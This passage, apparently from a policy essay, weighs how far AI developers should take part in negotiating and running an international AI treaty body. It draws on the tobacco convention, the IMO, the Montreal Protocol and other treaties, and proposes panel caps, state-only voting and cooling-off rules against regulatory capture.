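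The rule has a gap where the state itself sells tobacco. China's delegation has included officials from the body that runs its tobacco monopoly. An AI treaty could have a similar problem with governments that own shares in a developer.

Excluding AI developers completely would be a mistake because, unlike cigarettes, many AI models are useful and fairly safe. Regulators also need information that only the developers have, but a government can get it by requiring reports and testimony, without letting a company help decide its own penalty. Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco convention is therefore a better guide to licensing and enforcement than to research.

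### Shipping companies at the IMO

Companies can enter treaty negotiations through national delegations, as they do at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. InfluenceMap, a British research group, found in 2017 that 31 per cent of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. A *New York Times* investigation in 2021 estimated that as many as one in four delegates came from industry.

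The IMO's funding adds to the concern. Members pay largely according to the tonnage of their fleets, and many shipowners register their vessels in countries with low taxes. Transparency International reported in 2018 that Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas provided 43.5 per cent of members' contributions. A private company in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' register. Its staff had often spoken for the country at the IMO before the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to London himself in 2015 to ask for a target for cutting shipping's emissions.

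These figures show that the industry has unusual access, but not that it always gets what it wants. In October 2025 IMO members voted 57 to 49 to postpone a decision on charging ships for their emissions. The International Chamber of Shipping, the main trade body, had supported the plan, but the United States had threatened countries that voted for it.

AI developers could influence treaty talks through national delegations. A small state that accepts free advice from a developer could find that the adviser has written its negotiating position. Every delegate should have to disclose their employer, and delegations should not include anyone a developer pays.

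### Expertise, consent and capture

The case for letting developers into treaty negotiations is mostly practical. An inspection rule may fail if nobody has tried it in a real data centre, and a treaty that the main American companies oppose has little chance of winning two-thirds of the vote in the Senate. The chemical industry helped with both problems for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Seeking companies' consent can weaken a treaty, however. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. Developers could use a seat in the negotiations to delay a rule or to shape it so that their own models pass easily. Regulators might also come to see the problem as the companies do, even without bribery or bad faith, because they depend on the companies for data and perhaps for their next jobs. Critics call this regulatory capture.

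Smaller states have the most to lose when developers take part in treaty negotiations. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN finding that only seven countries belonged to all seven of the most prominent AI initiatives, while about a hundred belonged to none. If developers gained seats, Kenya might have less influence than Anthropic over a safety standard. Funding their travel would help small states a little, but they mainly need access to technical staff who do not work for a developer.

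Industry capture is a greater danger for a treaty on frontier AI than it was for the ozone treaty. The Montreal Protocol's committees included companies that wanted to keep the old chemicals, but also makers of substitutes, who gained from strict limits. Frontier developers compete fiercely, but they could all save money if testing were easier. An expert panel should therefore also include insurers, hospital security staff and academics who have no contracts with the developers.

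### Designs for an AI body

No single form of participation suits every task, so an AI body could give developers different roles in different parts of its work.

| Task | Closest model | Role for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Formats for test results and incident reports | ITU | Propose and draft standards, which states approve |
| Advice on capability thresholds | Montreal Protocol | A minority of the expert panel |
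| Inspection methods | Chemical Weapons Convention | Host trials and suggest ways to protect secrets |
| Shared computing centre | Intelsat | Invest and vote on commercial matters, with a cap |
| Licences, limits and penalties | Tobacco convention | Give evidence on the public record, but take no part in the decision |

Giving developers a vote, as the ILO gives employers, would be simpler and might make the results easier for them to accept. But it would also give them power over the limits on their own products, with no organised group to counterbalance them. Only states should vote, at least until such a group exists.

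Suppose the body is deciding whether to lower its threshold for declaring a training run from 10²⁶ operations to 3 × 10²⁵, because better methods have made smaller runs more dangerous. It asks a panel of 30 experts, of whom at most nine work for developers and no two for the same corporate group. Developers must supply data on recent runs. The body's staff check the data and remove trade secrets, so that Google's expert does not see OpenAI's methods.

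The panel publishes its estimate and any dissent within 60 days. Members whose employer has a run between the two thresholds can answer the panel's questions but cannot help reach its conclusion. States then decide by a two-thirds majority vote. The vote goes ahead even if the panel misses its deadline, so developers cannot win by delay.

Member states should fund the body through compulsory contributions set by a fixed formula. If developers pay too, their fee should depend on their computing power and give them no extra seats. Senior staff should wait perhaps two years before joining a company they have regulated. That rule might put off some good engineers, so the body would have to pay well.

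Developers could begin trial inspections before any treaty exists. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, could ask an American company to let it test a method for checking training records. But inspectors would learn fairly little from a trial at the company's London office if the chips were in Texas, and the American government could refuse to let them in.
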